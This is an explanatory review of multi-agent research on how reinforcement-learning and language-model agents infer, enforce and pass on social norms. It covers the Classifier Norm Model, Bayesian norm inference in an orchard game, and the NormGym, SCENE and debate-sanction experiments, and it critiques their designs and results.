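The bandwagon effect can also lead a group to settle on blue, the colour that no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early and zap those that don't plant, their classifiers learn to approve of blue planters. The bonus then strengthens the pattern. Blue outcomes were common enough to stand out in Vinitsky and colleagues' plots of the groups' final outcomes.

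If everyone in a blue group switched to red, half the agents would double their reward and the other half would lose nothing, according to the rough figures in the table. But a single agent that starts planting red grows very few red berries and risks more zaps. Blue is better than an even mix, so a group that settles on blue may be better off than one that never coordinates. The model rewards agents for agreeing with the group about what to punish, whether or not the norm is a good one.

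Groups might avoid such outcomes if norms were selected by their results. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) simulates this. The norm is a table of how much an agent in each role rewards or penalises agents in every other role. A search procedure makes random changes to the table and keeps those that raise the group's average payoff after a small deduction for each rule.

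In one of their games, agents choose whether to forage, hunt, clean or be soldiers. Hunting earns a higher reward than foraging, but only if enough neighbours hunt too. Cleaning and soldiering earn no reward, although the settlement may need both. Selfish learners all became foragers. For a settlement with a waste problem, the search found a norm under which hunters penalise foragers by 1.45 and give cleaners a reward of 0.60. Groups with norms like this did better than groups of selfish or altruistic learners.

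However, Yaman and colleagues' agents apply the table automatically rather than choosing whether to punish. Their sanctions also move resources from one agent to another, whereas zaps only destroy value. The simulation supports choosing norms by their effect on the group, but its enforcement is built in, while the Classifier Norm Model has to produce enforcement through learning.

### Stopping the classifier from learning

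Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers partway through each run, after 50 million steps in the pollution game. For the berry game, the main text gives 50 million steps and the appendix gives 100 million. After that point, the agents kept learning how to behave and when to zap.

To test whether the classifiers needed to stop learning, Vinitsky and colleagues ran the pollution game ten times with classifiers that kept learning throughout. The collective return rose sharply early on, then quickly fell. They could not establish why, but they offer two possible explanations, both of which start from the norm's success.

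Random zaps could lead the classifiers to predict that the group punishes cooperation. Agents stop free-riding quickly, but they still zap at random now and then as they learn. With hardly any free riders left, most of these zaps hit agents that are cleaning as they should. If the classifiers learn to predict punishment for cleaning, the bonus encourages agents to zap cleaners more. Giving zaps and non-zaps equal weight in training could make this worse. If all the remaining targets look alike and agents zap them at random, the best prediction for each is exactly 0.5, which is enough to earn the bonus.

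The other explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned because the new training data no longer includes examples of it. Once free riders disappear, the classifiers get no more records of agents zapping them. The classifiers then stop classifying free-riding as something the group disapproves of, so agents stop punishing it and it comes back.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by checking whom the agents zap as the return falls. If the first is right, zaps on cooperators should increase before free-riding resumes. If the second is right, zaps on free riders should become less likely. Replaying old records during training might prevent forgetting and would probably help with the first problem too.

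Freezing the classifiers works, but it makes the norm hard to revise. If the orchard changes and the group needs to punish something new, the classifiers cannot learn it. Designers also have to choose when to freeze them. Vinitsky and colleagues did so by watching a trial run until the classifiers' accuracy passed 90%, which a group of agents from different companies couldn't easily do for itself.

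### Private records and different bonuses

In a second ablation, also with ten runs of the pollution game, each agent's classifier learned only from sanctions that the agent had observed directly. These groups still did better than groups without the model, so the model's advantage over ordinary learners doesn't come entirely from more information about distent events. They did worse than groups with public records, presumably because each classifier had few examples to learn from. Public sanctions help only agents that can learn from them, however, and Li and colleagues found that language models in NormGym learned much more from their own punishments than from those of others.

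The third ablation set both the bonus and the penalty to 0.9. The penalty for zapping against the prediction was then no longer larger than the bonus. It was also smaller than the value of an apple, so an agent could profit by zapping a well-behaved rival to take its apple. The return fell slightly but stayed above that of ordinary learners, so the exact ratio of bonus to penalty doesn't seem to matter much, at least in this game.

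### Is it the classifier or the motive?

All three of these ablations keep both the classifier and a bonus for following its predictions, so none of them separates the effect of learning the norm from the effect of being rewarded for enforcing it. Vinitsky and colleagues also trained classifiers that had no influence on the agents, but only to measure how accurate the classifiers became.

The missing experiment would give agents the prediction as an input without any bonus. This probably wouldn't help much, because an agent that zaps a distant free rider spends time and gets nothing directly in return. A second group could receive the bonus without seeing the prediction, and would have to learn from its rewards when zapping earns the bonus. Comparing both groups with the full model and with ordinary learners would show how much the prediction and the bonus each contribute. Researchers would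 also need to track the number and targets of zaps because, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out, a zap is both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply with it.

The comparison shows that a learned norm and a motive to enforce it can together improve cooperation, but not that representing the norm is enough by itself.

A later experiment comes closer to separating the two, although it replaces the learned classifier with a rule chosen by the designers. *Altared Environments* uses an adapted berry game with 16 agents and builds on a hand-written rule from earlier work by Köster and colleagues. It compares three conditions:

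| Condition | Effect of zapping on the zapper | Is the rule on display? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free sanctioning | None | There is no rule |
| Hidden rule | Gains 10 if the target isn't red, loses 10 if it is | No |
| Altar | The same as with the hidden rule | Yes, on an "altar" in the middle of the map |

A punished agent loses 10 in every condition. An agent that steps on the altar sees the approved colour, red, and keeps it in memory. The hidden-rule and altar groups have the same motive to punish, so the difference between them should come from the altar showing the approved colour.

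The agents with free sanctioning never settled on a colour. Both other groups turned more than 95% of the field red. The altar group did so sooner and had the highest return from berries after subtracting the losses of zapped agents. It also kept punishing free riders, while the hidden-rule group largely stopped punishing and still had several agents that free-rode or planted other colours.

On this evidence, rewarding agents for punishing according to a fixed rule accounts for most of the coordination on one colour, and displaying the rule increases it further. It is unclear why the display helped, because the altar showed red throughout training and so gave agents no information that they couldn't learn from the rewards for zapping. A better test would change the altar's colour between episodes, and the rewards to match, so that agents had to read the altar to know whom to punish. *Altared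 Environments* leaves changing norms to future work and doesn't report how many times each condition was run.

*Normative Modules* (2024) gives a language-model agent a component for learning which institution its community treats as authoritative, and finds that the agent generally follows that institution more than an agent without the component does. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on records of behaviour and sanctions, then tested it on norms it hadn't seen. Training it only to judge whether other agents' actions broke the norm left its joint success at 0%, the same as before training. Training it only to choose permitted actions raised the figure to 2.0%, and training it on both raised it to 13.7%, so learning to judge violations helped this model only when combined with training on its own actions.

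## Can an agent infer a group's rules by watching it?

An agent can learn what a group forbids by watching punishment, but only after someone has broken a rule. It can also learn from what others avoid doing. If three agents that earn a reward for every apple all walk past the same ripe apple, a rule against taking it would explain why. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built agents that reason this way. Their experiments include no punishment, so the agents have to learn the rules from what others do and don't do.

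### One set of norms for everyone

Each agent assumes that the others may be following a single shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. A norm then shows up as behaviour that self-interest can't explain. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, had proposed that people reason about unfamiliar social settings in this way, and their model predicted people's guesses about norms very well. (Tan is the Zhi-Xuan of the later paper.)

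The assumption makes learning much easier, because every agent's actions are evidence about the same rules. The agents also assume that everyone else already knows the norms for certain. This is false in a group of beginners, but it means each agent doesn't have to work out what the others believe.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call their formal model a norm-augmented Markov game. It adds two things to each agent in an ordinary Markov game:

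- a prior, which gives the probability the agent initially assigns to each possible set of norms, and
- a cost for violating each norm, which measures how much the agent minds breaking it.

Here, an agent believes in a norm if it thinks agents comply with it at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time, where ε is a small allowance for violations. The group is in a "normative equilibrium" when everyone's beliefs agree, everyone expects to comply that often, and nobody gains by deviating, given the violation costs. If those costs are high enough, a set of norms that everyone firmly believes in will be stable, even if the norms are bad.

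### Writing rules and planning around them

For an agent m, a square c and a river r, the ban on taking apples from someone else's land (actions; forbidden effect) and the cleaner's duty (trigger; goal; deadline) look like this:

- ⟨Move(m, c); Apple(c) and Foreign(c)⟩
- ⟨Dirt(r) > 0.3 and Role(m) = cleaner; Cleaned(m, r); 20 steps⟩

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated 68 candidate rules by combining such conditions and varying the numbers. Of these, 31 are prohibitions, such as "don't take an apple with fewer than three apples around it" or "don't move while facing north". The other 37 are obligations, mostly to clean the river at some level of pollution or to pay someone after some number of steps.

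To act, an agent plans ahead with a model of how the world works. It estimates the long-run value of action a in state s as

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R_P + 0.9 × V(s′)]

where T is the probability of each next state s′, R_P is the reward minus the cost of any broken prohibitions, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available in s′. When an obligation is triggered, the agent stops collecting apples and plans the quickest way to meet the goal, still counting the cost of any prohibitions it would break. If several obligations are triggered, it deals with them in order.

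This keeps planning manageable, but the agent doesn't prepare for obligations. A cleaner may wander far from a river that is 29% polluted and then have trouble getting back within 20 steps.

### How one action changes a belief

The observer uses the same planner to predict others. For each candidate rule, it works out how valuable each action would be to the agent it is watching if the rule held, and assumes that better actions are more likely:

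P(a | norm) ∝ exp(Q_norm(s, a))

Bayes' rule then gives the new belief. It is simplest to write with odds, the probability that the norm holds divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × P(a | norm) / P(a | no norm)

In the experiments, every candidate rule started with a probability of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose an agent is three times as likely to leave a certain apple alone if a norm forbids taking it. Each time the observer sees an agent leave such an apple, the odds triple:

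| Compliant acts seen | Odds | Probability that the norm holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/19 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 3/19 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 9/19 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 27/19 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 81/19 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 243/19 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 729/19 | 0.97 |

The sixth observation takes the belief past 0.95, the threshold above which the learner in the first experiment complied with a norm.

How much a violation lowers the observer's belief in the norm depends on how likely the violation is with and without the norm. If agents leave the apple 90% of the time with the norm and 30% of the time without it, each compliant act still triples the odds that the norm holds. A violation divides those odds by seven, because agents take the apple 10% of the time with the norm and 70% of the time without it. After six compliant acts, one violation reduces the belief from 0.97 to 0.85, and the observer needs two more compliant acts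 to pass the threshold again. If the violation comes first, the belief falls below 0.01, and the observer needs eight compliant acts instead of six.

The factor of three is only an illustration. In the experiments, an apple was worth 1 and breaking a prohibition carried a penalty of 1. If we ignore what happens afterwards, an agent using the formula to choose between taking an apple and leaving it leaves it 27% of the time without the norm and 50% of the time with it. The factor is then about 1.9, so the observer needs ten observations. An agent that walks away from a square with no apple provides almost no evidence, because it would probably have done the same without the norm.

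There are 2⁶⁸ possible sets of rules, about 300 billion billion, so the observer can't track the probability of each set. It updates its belief in each rule separately, as if that rule were the only one.

### Weighing a norm by its probability

Beliefs affect behaviour through the agent's reward. With several candidate norms, the reward becomes

R′ = R − Σ p × C × v

where p is again the agent's belief in a norm and C its cost of violation, the sum runs over the norms, and v is 1 if the action breaks the norm and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an apple worth 1 is on a neighbour's land and is also the last in its patch. The agent gives a probability of 0.6 to a norm against taking apples from neighbours and 0.5 to a norm against taking last apples, and breaking either costs 1. The expected cost is 1.1, so the agent leaves the apple, although it isn't very confident in either norm.

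The shortcuts the agents used in the experiments give different results. With a threshold of 0.95, an agent would ignore both norms and take the apple. An agent that drew a random set of norms, including each norm with the probability it assigned to that norm, would ignore both one time in five. Random draws make agents try norms they don't yet believe in, which matters when nobody knows the norms to begin with.

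### Watching three experienced agents

The first experiment put one learner among three experienced agents for 300 steps. The experienced agents were certain of up to five norms. The full set had two prohibitions on taking apples and three obligations, including the cleaner's duty to clean the river and the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran each condition 13 times, as in the other experiments.

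The learner acquired most of the five norms within 300 steps, including some that the experienced agents only occasionally had to act on. (Language models in NormGym, by contrast, hardly improved their beliefs after seeing others comply, as Li and colleagues found.) But it also learned many rules that nobody was following:

| Share of the episode | Active norms the learner had found | Accepted rules that were active norms |
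| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 57% | 43% |
| 75% | 79% | 34% |
| 100% | 83% | 32% |

By the end, the learner had found about four of the five norms, but it had also accepted roughly nine rules that were not among them. When only one norm was active, 6% of the rules it accepted were correct.

Some of these mistakes came from overlapping rules. A cleaner that cleans a river at 45% pollution complies with a rule that sets the limit at 30% and also with one that sets it at 40%. Suppose six such acts are each three times as likely if at least one of the rules holds as if neither does. Updating the rules separately gives each a probability of 0.97. Updating them jointly gives each only about 0.51, because either rule alone is enough to explain the behaviour, and gives a probability of 0.99 that at least one holds. The learner's method can't make this correction. But accepting both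 rules is fairly harmless here, since an agent that always cleans at 30% never breaks the 40% rule.

Other mistakes could restrict the learner for no reason. For example, it sometimes concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% polluted. The river never got that dirty because the others kept cleaning it. The planner may have treated the cleaning as evidence for this rule, since an agent that can't move when the river is dirty has a good reason to keep it clean. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call these "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

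The learner also missed a norm that was in force. After 300 steps, it gave the farmer's duty to pay an average probability of only 0.4. To pay, the farmer had to chase down its cleaner, which it often had trouble doing. A farmer that can't catch its cleaner looks much like one that has no duty to pay. A better learner would need to consider whether an agent was able to comply before counting its failure as evidence against the norm.

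### Do the norms help?

The second experiment compared groups in which the experienced agents followed all five norms with groups in which they followed none. With the norms, the group's total reward kept rising throughout the episode and few orchards dried up. Without them, orchards dried up quickly and the group collected less.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from cleaning the river. The ban on picking apples in sparse areas had little effect, perhaps because agents had to leave about as many apples uneaten as the ban saved for later.

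This comparison provides little evidence about learning, because three of the four agents had the norms from the start. They also had a built-in motive to comply, so the experiment changes knowledge and motive together. Punishment can't explain the result, because there was none. The comparison also shows that a particular set of norms can help a group whose members are motivated to follow it.

### Passing norms on

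Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether a group's norms survive as its members die and are replaced. Six agents lived in the orchard, two in each of three roles, and three of the six agents knew the norms at the start. Agents had staggered ages and a fixed lifespan. When one died, a newcomer took over its role, starting with a belief of only 0.05 in every rule.

The ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. A newcomer could watch five other agents, all subject to the ban. Newcomers did not reliably learn the obligations even when agents lived for 600 steps, twice as long as the learner had needed to pick up most of them in the first experiment. Eventually every agent forgot the obligations, including those that had once complied.

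One reason is that newcomers had fewer examples. A new cleaner could learn the cleaner's duty only from the other cleaner, and only when the river was dirty enough. Another likely reason is that agents drew a new set of norms every ten steps. If an agent was halfway through fulfilling an obligation and the new draw left it out, the agent gave up and went back to picking apples. An agent that is 90% sure of an obligation includes it in three draws in a row 73% of the time, but one that is 50% sure does so only 12.5% of the time. Each abandoned attempt also gives others less reason to believe in the obligation, so they abandon it more often.

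This second cause is a flaw in how the agents acted, not how they learned. Agents that kept to an obligation until its deadline would probably pass it on better, so the experiment doesn't show that obligations in general are too hard to pass on by example.

### Norms from nothing

In the last experiment, three learners started with a belief of 0.05 in each of the 68 rules. Each agent's first random draw therefore contained three or four rules on average. When an agent happened to follow one, the others saw it and became slightly more confident that the rule was a norm, so they followed it more often. This feedback resembles the bandwagon effect among Vinitsky and colleagues' agents, but without punishment.

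Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tracked the agents' beliefs with two averages. If two agents hold a belief of 0.95 in a norm and the third holds 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.65. The geometric mean, the cube root of the three beliefs multiplied together, is 0.36, because one agent's low belief pulls it down sharply. The ordinary average rose gradually, and the geometric mean rose sharply later, when the last doubting agents accepted the norm. These curves cover only the top norms that had passed 0.95 by the end, so they don't show how often a norm gained some support and then lost it.

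Many of the norms that emerged were useless. In 8 of the 13 runs, the agents came to believe that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted. In 6 runs, they believed that nobody may move while facing east. A helpful norm, that agents in the "egalitarian" role must clean the river, also emerged in 8 runs.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think the likely cause is the built-in penalty for breaking a norm. An agent that believes in a norm against moving while facing east loses reward by breaking it, whether or not the norm does any good, and its compliance then convinces the other agents that the norm exists. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect better norms from agents that are more strategic about which norms they follow.

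### How much faster is it?

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan claim that their agents need orders of magnitude less experience, based on a comparison with two earlier systems. One is the Classifier Norm Model. The other is from *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020), in which 24 agents with different tastes learned which colour of berry to plant. Most of its runs lasted 10 million steps, over 30,000 times as long as a 300-step episode.

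The comparison is across papers, and the agents had different tasks and started with very different knowledge:

| | Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | Köster and colleagues | Vinitsky and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experience | 300 steps | 10 million steps in most runs | 50 million steps before the classifiers stopped learning |
| Task | Learn existing norms | Form a convention from nothing | Form a norm and enforce it |
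| Knowledge of the world | A reasonably accurate model | None | None |
| Candidate rules | 68, including the correct ones | None | None |
| Reason to comply | Built-in cost of violation | Own reward | Own reward, including losses from zaps |

Köster and colleagues' agents began with random neural networks, so they also had to learn how to move and what berries were worth. The agents could sanction each other by zapping, but groups settled on a colour more thoroughly when zapping was disabled, so the system also isn't a clear example of learning from sanctions.

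The emergence experiment is a closer match, because its agents also start without a shared norm and still converge within 300 steps. But they have the world model, the list of rules and the motive to comply. The method also replaces experience with computation, because the observer has to work out how each agent it watches would act under each of the 68 rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that this makes their agents slower to run.

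So the learning is fast, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that speed comes from representing norms as rules. To find out, researchers could give a reward-only learner the same model of the orchard and the same penalty for each violation, then count the steps it needs before it complies. NormGym does compare different learners in the same environment. Reward learners that trained for a million steps on each norm reached at most 12.7% joint success, while the best language model reached 55.3% after 200 steps of interaction. But the language model could also draw on its earlier training.

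### Combining rules with habits

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan prefer explicit rules for norms that agents need to combine, apply to new situations, explain or argue about. They suggest that rituals and other practices may be better represented as habits or skills, which agents can learn from reward.

Their main practical argument is that recognising compliant behaviour is easier than producing it. An agent can use a rule to check whether it has paid the cleaner on time, but planning a route to a moving cleaner takes a lot of computation. The agent could instead learn the route as a habit and use the rule to check the result. Agents might also learn the motive to comply from reward, even if they infer the norms. Learned networks could speed up the inference by identifying rules worth considering.

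Köster and colleagues' results fit this division of labour. Their agents formed conventions by habit alone, sometimes planting a colour they didn't prefer, but couldn't switch quickly when the majority's preferred colour changed between episodes. They also didn't fill the whole field with one colour, because each agent preferred eating to planting. Köster and colleagues suggest that overcoming this free-riding may require agents that plan ahead.

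Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan propose that agents follow learned rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones, and agree on new norms when that is worth the effort. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) similarly argues for approximating what people would agree on in a fair process, using only as much effort as the required accuracy demands. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) combines rule learning with reinforcement learning in a working system whose rules allow exceptions.

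### Relaxing the assumptions

Later work relaxes several of the assumptions, though usually one at a time and often for problems other than norms.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to infer the rules behind an agent's behaviour without listing the possibilities in advance. A language model writes short programs that could have produced the behaviour, and the method weighs them using Bayes' rule. In a grid world, it predicted people's actions about as well as other people did. But it models individuals, so it doesn't show whether a program describes a personal routine or a norm that the whole group shares.

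An observer that predicts what other agents will do by computing plans for them needs to know their goals. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) infers shared constraints and individual preferences together. From 20 unlabelled routes, half by agents that liked grass and half by agents that liked rocks, the method worked out that water was off limits. It also marked some squares as forbidden because no agent had gone there, much as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner inferred prohibitions that did not exist. The method considers a square as possibly forbidden only if no agent entered it, so it would miss any norm that an agent had broken even once.

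**The ability to comply.** In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a robot that watches two others carry an object and infers what one of them is physically unable to do. The other carrier's movements provide evidence because it has to compensate for its partner's limits. A similar method might distinguish a farmer that can't catch the cleaner to pay it from one that doesn't have to pay. However, the simulated carriers choose their actions using the same model that the observer uses to interpret those actions, and real agents might not follow that model.

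**Useless norms.** *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (Li, Petruchik and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Bayesian method for medicine, where adopting a pointless rule could do harm. Its agents test candidate norms in practice as well as watching what others do. They learned two real clinical protocols and did not come to believe strongly in any of 30 decoy norms.

**The assumption of one shared set of norms** fails if subgroups follow different norms. Suppose half of a group follows the apple norm and leaves the apple 90% of the time, while the other half leaves it only 30% of the time. An observer then sees 60% compliance. With the factors in the earlier example, its belief in the norm rises in the long run only if compliance exceeds about 64%. It will therefore conclude that there is no norm, although half the group follows one. Alcaraz reviews methods that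 group agents by their behaviour, which would let an observer look for norms within each subgroup.

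## Can language-model agents learn a community's unwritten norms?

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner could find only norms on its list of 68 candidate rules. A language model needs no such list, since it can express almost any hypothesis in words. But it was trained on text about many human norms, which makes its learning hard to test. A model that joins the back of a queue may have inferred that this group queues, or it may be relying on its training. Researchers therefore invent arbitrary norms, place a newcomer in a group that already follows them, and check whether the newcomer learns them.

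### Which chieftain to believe

In an early experiment, *Normative Modules*, agents in a village called Skymeadow can harvest five kinds of fruit. The norm itself is public, since one or more chieftains announce at every step which fruit everyone should pick. The background agents are scripted either to all obey the same chieftain or to ignore the only one there is, and they criticise anyone who does otherwise. The newcomer, which runs on GPT-4, starts with little more than an instruction to be a good citizen. It has to find out which chieftain, if any, is the group's classification institution, the source that members consult when deciding what to criticise.

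The module that helps it works as follows:

1. For each action the newcomer is considering, the language model predicts whether the villagers would criticise it and whether each chieftain would.
2. A learning rule called the weighted majority algorithm reduces the weight of any chieftain whose verdicts differ from the villagers'.
3. The newcomer picks an action, counting criticism predicted from the chieftains it trusts as a cost.

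If each mismatch halves a chieftain's weight, a chieftain whom nobody obeys will, after three mismatches, have an eighth of the weight of one with none. Learning can therefore be quick, and in the experiments the newcomer's behaviour settled within four to eight steps.

When the villagers obeyed one of several chieftains, the newcomer with the module picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time in every setting. Without the module, it often failed to settle on that fruit, especially in small groups. When the villagers ignored the only chieftain, the newcomer without the module kept obeying him despite the criticism. The newcomer with the module also obeyed him when there was only one villager to criticise it, but hardly ever when there were five.

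The module changes the newcomer's motive as well as its knowledge, because it turns expected criticism into a penalty. A newcomer without it may have understood whom the villagers obeyed but not cared enough about their remarks. The experiment had only three runs per setting. It also didn't model the harvest, so "cooperation" here only means picking the same fruit as everyone else. The agents' statements are also an unreliable guide to their actions. In one published conversation, four agents all pick bananas after urging each other to diversify the harvest.

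### Fifty norms that nobody announces

NormGym has no chieftains. Li and colleagues put the newcomer in a grid that represents a café, with five to nine other agents in orange, green or blue shirts. It has to reach a target, such as the counter or a chair, and then leave. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red cross for one step, which everyone can see. The 50 norms belong to four families:

| Family | Norms | Example |
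| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on four turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step left from the counter, then straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts sit top left, green bottom left, blue bottom right |

The newcomer earns 10 for each of its two goals and loses 0.1 per step, 5 for a collision and 20 for breaking the norm. A single violation therefore cancels the reward from both goals, and the newcomer never gains by breaking a norm it knows. One background agent always ignores the norm, so there are violations to watch.

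Learning stops after 200 steps. The newcomer then uses its last written statement of the norm in six tests, three in the café and three in another building, such as a bank or a library. Joint success requires reaching both goals without a violation, while task success gives half credit for reaching one.

| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success elsewhere | Task success in the café |
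| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Best of four smaller language models | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| Better of two reward learners | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best person on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

The human figures cover 25 of the norms. About four people attempted each norm, and the figures include only the best performer on each. They show that people can solve the tasks, but not how well a typical person does.

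The stronger models performed almost as well in another building, so they had learned more than a safe path through the café. But they had different strengths. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.7% of café tests with queueing norms and 30.3% of those with allocation norms, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 20.8% and 48.5%, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro never succeeded with a procedure norm.

### Two comparisons

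The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's scores with and without the norm is mostly due to knowledge of the norm, since little else differed between the two conditions. When given the norm, the model still failed 9.3% of tests, which is roughly how often it couldn't carry out a norm it had been told.

The gap between language models and reward learners is much harder to interpret. The reward learners were small neural networks that started from scratch on each norm, without the language models' earlier training. They also received lists of numbers instead of pictures and descriptions, and nobody told them that there might be a norm.

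The penalties seem to have been their biggest problem. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one of the two kinds of network completed every task in the café. With them, its task success dropped to 10.7%, and it chose to wait on 55% of steps. Waiting is a reasonable policy early in training. An agent that reaches both goals in 20 steps but breaks the norm twice scores 20 − 2 − 40 = −22, whereas one that stands still for 20 steps scores −2.

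Li and colleagues then added a reward for every step towards the goal. This raised the other network's task success from 16.0% to 54.7% but lowered its joint success from 12.7% to 7.3%, so getting the agent to move did not teach it the norm. For some norms, the networks also lacked necessary information. Their inputs showed whether they had moved on the last turn but not on earlier turns, so under the rule against moving four turns in a row, they couldn't tell how many moves they had left. Adding a counter to the state would fix this, as it does for norms with deadlines. The poor scores are therefore weak evidence about what reward learning could do with better inputs and a gentler penalty.

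### Learning from one's own mistakes

The newcomers' written beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the newcomers kept breaking the norm and being punished. Most of the improvement followed a newcomer's own violations. (GPT-5.6 Sol graded the beliefs, including its own, and human raters agreed with about 70% of its grades.)

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without punishment. NormGym punishes every violation, so the first unpunished move should have been enough to reject the rule. The model revised this belief only at step 96, when it was punished for a move of its own. Most human participants reported learning by watching others, or equally from others and from their own mistakes.

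The set-up may account for part of this difference. The prompt states in words when a newcomer has been punished, but punishments of others appear only as red crosses in the current picture. The newcomer's memory keeps up to five of its own older violations and none of anyone else's. If a green agent gets a cross at step 30, the newcomer has to notice it and write it down, or it will soon lose the evidence. A fairer test would record everyone's punishments in the same way.

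Even the best newcomers wrote many unnecessary rules. Claude Opus 5 often wrote four or more for a single norm. Of all its rules, 43% were spurious, meaning that the norm neither stated nor implied them, and another 29% repeated things already in its instructions, such as avoiding collisions. For one queueing norm, it described the queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to avoid. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote fewer rules, and a larger share of them (34%) were at least partly correct, yet it had lower joint success. Extra prohibitions often don't reduce joint success, because an agent that avoids a permitted area can still finish its task without a violation. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner also inferred prohibitions that nobody was following.

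To test whether GPT-5.6 Sol was merely imitating, Li and colleagues gave all the background agents a habit unrelated to the norm, such as pausing after every move. They used eight norms on which the model had a perfect score. It kept that score on six and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the two norms that forbid a door, and on one of them it took the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing and giving way. The test is mild because it includes only norms the model had already mastered.

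Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms brought only small gains on the other 17, although the model did learn the training tasks. For example, training it to judge other agents' moves raised its share of correct verdicts from 53.4% to 79.9% but did not improve its joint success. Training it to pick the true norm from a list brought joint success to 3.9%. Training on both judgements and permitted actions worked best, with joint success of 13.7%. Training on actions alone gave almost the same task success but much lower joint success, so learning to judge others seems to have helped the model avoid violations rather than finish more tasks. But its written beliefs still barely changed after it watched other agents, so it had not learned how to learn from them. Larger models might gain more from such training.

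### Unwritten norms in group chats

In NormGym, the newcomer is told in its prompt that a social norm may apply and is asked to infer it. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) gave no such hint. It put a model in a group chat with language-model agents that knew and followed a hidden norm, such as answering bad news with dark humour instead of sympathy, and reacted when the newcomer broke it.

After such a reaction, Claude Opus 4.7 apologised or changed its behaviour 84.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for Mistral Medium 3.1. Across the six models in the study, direct criticism led to an apology or a change in behaviour 80.4% of the time, and mockery 61.4%.

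Jacniacki and Bilski also looked for signs that the models had learned by watching. In chats where a model broke the norm at least once, they compared how many examples of the norm it had seen before its first violation with how often it broke the norm afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to commit fewer later violations when they had seen more examples (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The other four models showed no clear relationship.

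The two stronger models probably learned something from the examples. A norm that already suits a model's habits could produce the same pattern, because the model would break it late and rarely, but this should affect all six models, and four showed no correlation. This learning may be easier in a chat than in NormGym because the examples are text and the norms resemble real human norms.

The models' existing habits still interfered with their compliance. All six models broke norms of formal address much more often than norms of informal address, with average compliance of 64.3% for the formal norms and 99.3% for the informal ones. Testing only informal groups would have made the models look excellent at fitting in.

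### Getting into a debate

A red cross shows exactly who broke the norm and when. Groups of people often give less information and just stop replying to the person who broke it. In an experiment by Wynn and colleagues, two agents use this kind of sanction while discussing difficult exam questions. They follow an arbitrary norm, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji in every message or writing "velmish" instead of "a". A newcomer, the small model Gemma 3 4B, answers more questions correctly when it can read the two agents' reasoning, but they share it only if the newcomer's latest message follows the norm. Otherwise they reply "No response." The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part increasingly often over 50 questions.

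The simplest newcomer has only a memory of the last ten debates. The others also have a module, run by a second model, that edits each message before the newcomer sends it. Wynn and colleagues compared four modules:

- Direct Edit reads the group's conversations and makes the message resemble them, without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit first writes down the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit it.
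- Contrastive also writes a rule, after comparing the group's messages with those that the group refused to answer.
- Theory of Mind writes a rule too, after estimating what each member believes the norm to be.

Newcomers with only a memory rarely followed the norm, even when they ran on Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. Wynn and colleagues conclude that language models need a separate component for norms. But the newcomers' prompts also differ. The instructions for the memory-only newcomer never mention a norm, and advise it to look for constructive ways to restart the conversation if the others won't engage. The prompts for the rule-writing modules state that a hidden norm exists, and the Theory of Mind module's prompt recommends looking out for symbols and emoticons. Some of the modules' benefit may come from these hints. Researchers could test this by giving the same hints to a newcomer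 that has only a memory.

A separate component can also help where no group is involved. In *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) added one that infers an environment's hidden rules from an agent's experience and then guides the agent. Average scores on five text-based tasks rose by 14 to 19 points.

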